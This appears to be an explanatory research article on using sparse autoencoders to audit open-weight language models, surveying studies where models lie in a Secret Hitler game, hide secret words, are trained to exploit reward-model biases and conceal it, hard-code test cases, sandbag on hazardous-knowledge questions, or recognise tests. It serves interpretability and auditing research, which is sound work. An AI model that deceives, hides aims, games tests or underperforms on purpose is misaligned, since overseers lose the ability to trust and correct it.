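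Storing the weights at 4 bits would let Llama 3.3 70B run on a much cheaper machine. The rounding also changes the activations, so a researcher who does this should measure the SAE's reconstruction error again before trusting the latents.

### The largest open models of 2026

DeepSeek's V4-Pro and V4-Flash are mixture-of-experts models that accept up to a million tokens of text. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in *DeepSeek releases V4 preview models* that V4-Pro was probably the largest open-weight model to date, ahead of Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1.

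As of late 2026, Neuronpedia includes V4-Flash among its models but doesn't identify any of its listed SAE releases as covering it. The entry may be for one of the site's other tools. V4-Pro, Kimi and GLM are not among the models. There also seems to be no public SAE for gpt-oss-120b. Neuronpedia's list is incomplete, since it leaves out Goodfire's SAEs for the full R1, and someone may have uploaded an SAE for one of these models without attracting much notice. But a researcher who wants to study the strongest open models will probably have to train their own SAEs.

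Goodfire wanted activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters, for three billion tokens. A simple script running at a plausible 100 tokens per second would have taken 347 days, so Goodfire collected them with a modified version of SGLang, an open-source program that runs large models quickly for many users at once.

Programs like SGLang are fast partly because they rearrange the work. They merge texts from different users into one batch, cut long texts into chunks, and split the model across GPUs, so no single GPU holds a complete result at every step. The activations for one document therefore come out in pieces, mixed with those of other documents. Goodfire made three main changes to deal with this:

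- It prepared all the text beforehand, so the model only had to read it. A model can process the tokens of an existing text in parallel, whereas it has to generate new text one token at a time.
- It copied the residual stream just after the MLP's output had been added, because by then the eight GPUs have combined their partial results.
- It put each copy in a buffer on the GPU so that the model could carry on. Separate processes then moved the data to ordinary memory, sorted it back into documents and wrote it to disk.

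A machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second this way, and ten such machines finished in six hours, using 480 GPU hours. The compressed activations took up about 33 terabytes. If a GPU costs $3 an hour to rent, the run would have cost about $1,440, so the engineering is probably a bigger obstacle for outsiders than the computing time.

Goodfire then trained an SAE on the activations and used it to steer Kimi's chain of thought as the model wrote it. Goodfire's post does not offer the SAE for download, and there appears to be no public copy. Outside researchers therefore know the method works at this size but cannot check what the latents represent.

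Goodfire also says that a useful SAE needs only tens of millions of training tokens for a smaller model but billions for one the size of Kimi K2 Thinking, because larger models represent more concepts and finer distinctions. The post includes no measurements of this. If Goodfire is right, the short training runs that seem to be enough for Qwen3-8B would not be enough for the largest open models.

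### Three reasons a behaviour can be out of reach

Even a researcher with plenty of memory may be unable to study a behaviour with a released SAE. The models that show the behaviour may have no released SAE, or the available SAEs may cover the wrong layer or have been trained on text unlike the text in which the behaviour occurs. Or no open model may show the behaviour, in which case a better SAE would not help.

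If no SAE exists for a model, someone with enough hardware can train one. If an existing SAE fits the model poorly, a little more training on suitable text may be enough, as it was for Gemma 4 E4B. If no open model shows a behaviour, researchers have to wait for one that does or train a model organism to show it.

A mismatch between an SAE's training text and the text being analysed is the hardest of these problems to notice, because the SAE still returns latents with plausible labels. Developers trained most of the base-model suites on web pages and similar documents, which contain few conversations between a user and an assistant. He et al. cut their documents to 1,024 tokens, far shorter than an AI agent's transcript of a long task. Language can also cause a mismatch, as in Karne's Serbian experiment.

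### Searching for deception in Llama 3.3 70B

Goodfire's SAE makes Llama 3.3 70B the largest model on which many researchers can look for latents tied to deception. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to use such latents to stop the model from lying.

DeLeeuw and colleagues adapted Secret Hitler, a party game in which a hidden minority has to deceive the majority. The model plays the minority's secret leader and reads the record of a game that has reached its decisive round. The other players ask which side it is on, and an honest answer will probably lose the game. All 38 models lied at least once, though the researchers tried each one only 2 to 30 times.

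They then searched Goodfire's labels for latents related to deception and set them to the lowest and highest values on Goodfire's dashboard. Across more than 100 latents, no setting made Llama 3.3 70B tell the truth. The same controls did stop it from mentioning bananas, so steering worked for a simple topic.

There are several possible explanations. The labels may be wrong. Lying may depend on many latents at once, or on layers that the SAE does not cover. Goodfire had also deleted latents for malicious behaviours before the release. The model may also not treat the lie as deception, since hiding one's role is an ordinary move in this kind of game. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, and DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

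The results with Gemma Scope were much the same. Latents labelled "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech" did not activate on most of the lies, and only one latent, for secrecy, activated reliably.

Their other experiment used unlabelled latents. They used 149 prompts to tempt Llama 70B to trade on inside information, and compared the latents in cases where it made the trade with those where it refused. The two groups formed separate clusters when plotted. This result is less impressive than it looks, because the latents may simply track whether the text involves carrying out a trade, which anyone can see by reading it. In the same comparison on Llama 8B, the latents that differed most had labels such as "Trade execution code patterns" and "Securities market regulation".

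### Deception in smaller models

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, had more success with steering, but they studied a much simpler behaviour. They gave Qwen3-4B a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden, and counted a reply as deceptive if the model did not reveal the word when a user asked for it. Using attribution graphs, they identified 112 transcoder latents that could change the outcome when steered.

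Turning down the ten most common of these made the model reveal the word in every case where it had been hiding it. Turning them up was much less reliable. It made the model hide the word in 21% of the cases where it had been revealing it, but made it reveal the word in half the cases where it had been hiding it.

They then steered pairs of latents to find which mattered most. Turning down the pair labelled "secrets/confidentiality" and "Obscuring information" removed the behaviour in every case, while other pairs among the ten removed it in 45.8% of cases on average. These effects are strong, but a model that keeps a secret because its instructions require it is being obedient, so the latents may be of little use for understanding a model that misleads the people instructing it.

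Lim and colleagues could not train their own transcoders, so they relied on published ones and used only Qwen3-4B. They could not repeat the experiment on another model or with a second set of transcoders, which shows how the available releases can determine what a small group can check.

SAEs have not detected lies better than simpler methods either. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared SAE latents with the full activations of Gemma 2 27B across several kinds of lie. The latents usually did as well or slightly worse, though they helped some probes in one setting, where the lies overlapped with safety-related signals. Limited computing power restricted the study to latents from one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and another layer might give a different result.

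### Model organisms built on Llama 3.3 70B

Researchers rarely know whether an ordinary model is hiding something, so several groups have trained Llama 3.3 70B to hide something specific. Examples include the secret-keeping models of Cywiński and colleagues and a model that secretly tries to get high scores from the system that graded its answers in training.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built this second model to reproduce one from an earlier Anthropic study, as described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025). Developers often train chat models with a reward model, a separate network that scores each reply. The researchers wrote documents claiming that reward models have 52 unusual biases, such as giving higher scores to replies that recommend films or add needless decimal places, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents. They then trained it to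 exploit the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. It almost never admitted its aim, even under persistent automated questioning.

With Goodfire's SAE, the researchers summed, across many conversations, each latent's activation on the token that opens the assistant's turn, and examined the 20 latents with the highest totals. Latent 30277 fired where the model was exploiting one of the preferences, whether by recommending a film, urging the user to vote or adding a country's population in brackets. It also fired on the training documents that described these preferences.

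This is encouraging because Goodfire had trained the SAE on the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, whereas the SAE in the earlier Anthropic study had also been trained on the documents about the preferences, a step that outsiders usually cannot repeat for a suspicious model. But in the original model, latent 30277 fires mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry and machine learning, so an auditor who saw only its usual examples would have little reason to suspect it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues knew what they were looking for and did not test whether someone who didn't know would have found the answer.

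Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran that kind of test on a much larger scale. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or being sceptical of AI regulation. They did this in two ways:

- training on conversations in which the model shows the behaviour;
- training on 40,000 invented documents that describe the behaviour.

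They also used two ways of training the models not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In each run it could chat with the model it was auditing and use one extra tool. It ended the run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour.

| Tool available to the auditor | Success rate |
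|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts written by another model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts written by another model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with openings written by another model | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not look inside the model. The tool based on Goodfire's SAE gave little benefit on any of the four kinds of model, though it helped in some individual cases. On one model, the auditor found the scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With the SAE, this rose to 8 of 16, because latents about AI governance and criticism of governments led the auditor to ask about AI policy. With three other tools, the auditor found it in 14 or 15 runs.

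The SAE's poor results may be partly due to how the researchers used it. They recorded latents while the model answered 50 general questions, but some of the hidden behaviours appear only in special circumstances. One model, for instance, gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. If none of the questions comes from such a person, the relevant latents are unlikely to fire. An SAE can reveal a behaviour only on text where the behaviour occurs, and choosing that text is often the hardest part of an audit.

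The auditor also failed to follow up on evidence it had. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test cases, and the SAE surfaced latents related to the input and output formats of competitive programming. The auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested the model on an impossible problem. The researchers think such failures may become less common as agents improve.

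### What a trained-in behaviour can show

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues could compare their tools because they knew the hidden behaviour in each of the 56 models. If a tool cannot find a behaviour that researchers deliberately put in a model organism, there is little reason to rely on it to find one that nobody planned.

Success is harder to interpret, because a behaviour instilled by narrow training may leave clearer traces than one that emerges over a model's whole development. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study. Their results also varied greatly with the training method. Averaged over all tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents, and in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned it from conversations. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*,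 which compares models before and after training, reports a similar pattern on the same 56 models. One of its methods greatly improved results on the models trained on documents but did little better than the baseline on those trained on conversations.

A benchmark in which every model has a hidden behaviour also cannot measure false alarms. The auditor in AuditBench is not penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. If 1 in 100 real models has a hidden behaviour, an audit that detects half of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would flag 5 models correctly and 99 wrongly out of every 1,000. An auditor therefore also needs to run the tool on models with no known hidden behaviour, although these may have undiscovered oddities.

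If the extra training reuses concepts that the model already had, an SAE trained on the ordinary model has latents for them, as with AI regulation. If the training creates a new direction in the activations, that direction will mostly end up in the reconstruction error, without a latent or label. An SAE that finds several trained-in behaviours may therefore still miss one that the model represents in a new way.

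A model organism is not evidence that ordinary training produces the same behaviour. Llama 3.3 70B can learn to conceal an aim, but we can't infer from this how often other models develop hidden aims.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It matters because a model that recognises a test might behave better during it than afterwards.

Nguyen and colleagues trained linear probes to separate test prompts from real ones in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained probes at all 80 layers, using six sets of examples, and kept the best layer for each set. The best probes, at layers 23 and 24, had AUROCs of about 0.82 and 0.83, compared with 0.58 for guessing from prompt length. When they applied one of the probes to prompts that researchers use to test models for deception, it classified every prompt in one set as a test, and 94% of those in another.

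The only released SAE for this model, from Goodfire, was trained on layer 50, more than 25 layers after the one where probes worked best. Later layers may keep the information, but researchers can't use a released SAE to examine the layer where the signal seems clearest, as they could with Gemma 3 27B.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether steering could undo sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. The model normally answered 58.6% correctly, and 15.6% when told to underperform. They measured how much of the difference each method recovered:

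recovery = (accuracy after steering − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6)

| Method | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with the probe's direction | under 5% | under 18% |
| Latent for Japanese emoticons | 21.8% | 25% |
| Best result with an SAE latent | 25% | 26% |
| Adding a sentence to the prompt saying the model is in real use | 83% | 51% |

The best SAE latent, the emoticon latent, recovered about a quarter of the hidden ability, but steering that only disrupted the model until it guessed at random would have recovered almost as much, about 22%. The questions have four options each, so random guessing would score 25%, and the sandbagging model scores below that because it avoids answers it knows to be right. Nguyen and colleagues say that the SAE steering may only have added noise, and the arithmetic supports that reading.

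The model also underperformed because the prompt told it to. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that it did so without using its awareness of being tested, which would explain why steering with the probe had almost no effect. They add that this awareness may be weaker in Llama 3.3 70B than in the leading commercial models, so Llama may not show the most worrying form of the behaviour.

Other researchers have studied evaluation awareness across many open models without using SAEs. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examines 15 models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, including the chat versions of all five sizes of Gemma 3. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of those five, so researchers could use SAEs to study the same behaviour across them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses probes and steering vectors on six models of 7 to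 49 billion parameters. Most of the six have at least one public SAE, but training a probe takes only examples of tests and ordinary conversations, which are easy to collect. For this behaviour, the missing SAEs may matter less than the lack of models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

### Unfaithful reasoning

A reasoning model's chain of thought is unfaithful when it does not reflect how the model reached its answer. For example, a model might switch its answer to B after a researcher adds a hint that a professor favours B, but not mention the hint. An SAE could help if one of its latents fired on the hint and removing that latent changed the answer back.

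The SAEs for the full R1 cover only layer 37, so a researcher could not use them to follow the hint's influence through the model. Goodfire's databases of example texts do not help either, because the experiment requires running the model on new prompts. The distilled 8B model has SAEs for every layer and runs on a single graphics card. But it learned by imitating R1, so it may have picked up R1's way of explaining itself without the underlying computation, and its chain of thought could be unfaithful for different reasons than R1's.

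Another difficulty is that Ma and colleagues found that many supposed reasoning latents respond to particular words. A chain of thought can contain all the usual words of careful reasoning and still leave out what decided the answer, so a latent that tracks those words would fire equally on faithful and unfaithful reasoning. Researchers would need to compare the two cases using the same question and similar wording, with a hint that affects the answer in only one.

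### Long autonomous tasks

All three obstacles apply to long autonomous tasks. The open models most likely to manage such tasks are recent and very large, and they appear to have no public SAE. V4-Pro, for instance, can read a million tokens, but its weights take up 1.6 terabytes at 8 bits. Llama 3.3 70B has an SAE, but Goodfire trained it on chatbot conversations, which rarely resemble an agent's record of commands, error messages and files. A smaller open model may fail at a long task before it does anything of interest, such as hiding a mistake or working around a restriction.

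An SAE with an L0 of 121, like Goodfire's, would produce about 12 million latent activations on an agent transcript of 100,000 tokens. Nobody can read that many, so a researcher has to choose a few latents in advance and watch only those. A latent that wrongly fires on one token in 10,000 would give ten false positives in that transcript. Reconstruction error may also be larger that late in a text. It rose with position in Google DeepMind's tests on Gemma 2, though those tests stopped at 1,024 tokens.

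Neuronpedia's API for Llama 3.3 70B cannot fill the gap, because it accepts only short prompts. Nguyen and colleagues describe their short prompts as a significant simplification of the cases they worry about most, such as an agent that writes code over a long session and could insert a backdoor. To study such a case with an SAE, a researcher would need to record complete runs, train or adapt an SAE on them, and check the reconstruction error late in the run as well as at the start. The existing suites provide a starting point for models of up to about 30 billion parameters, but for the largest open models the researcher would first have to do what Goodfire did with Kimi.
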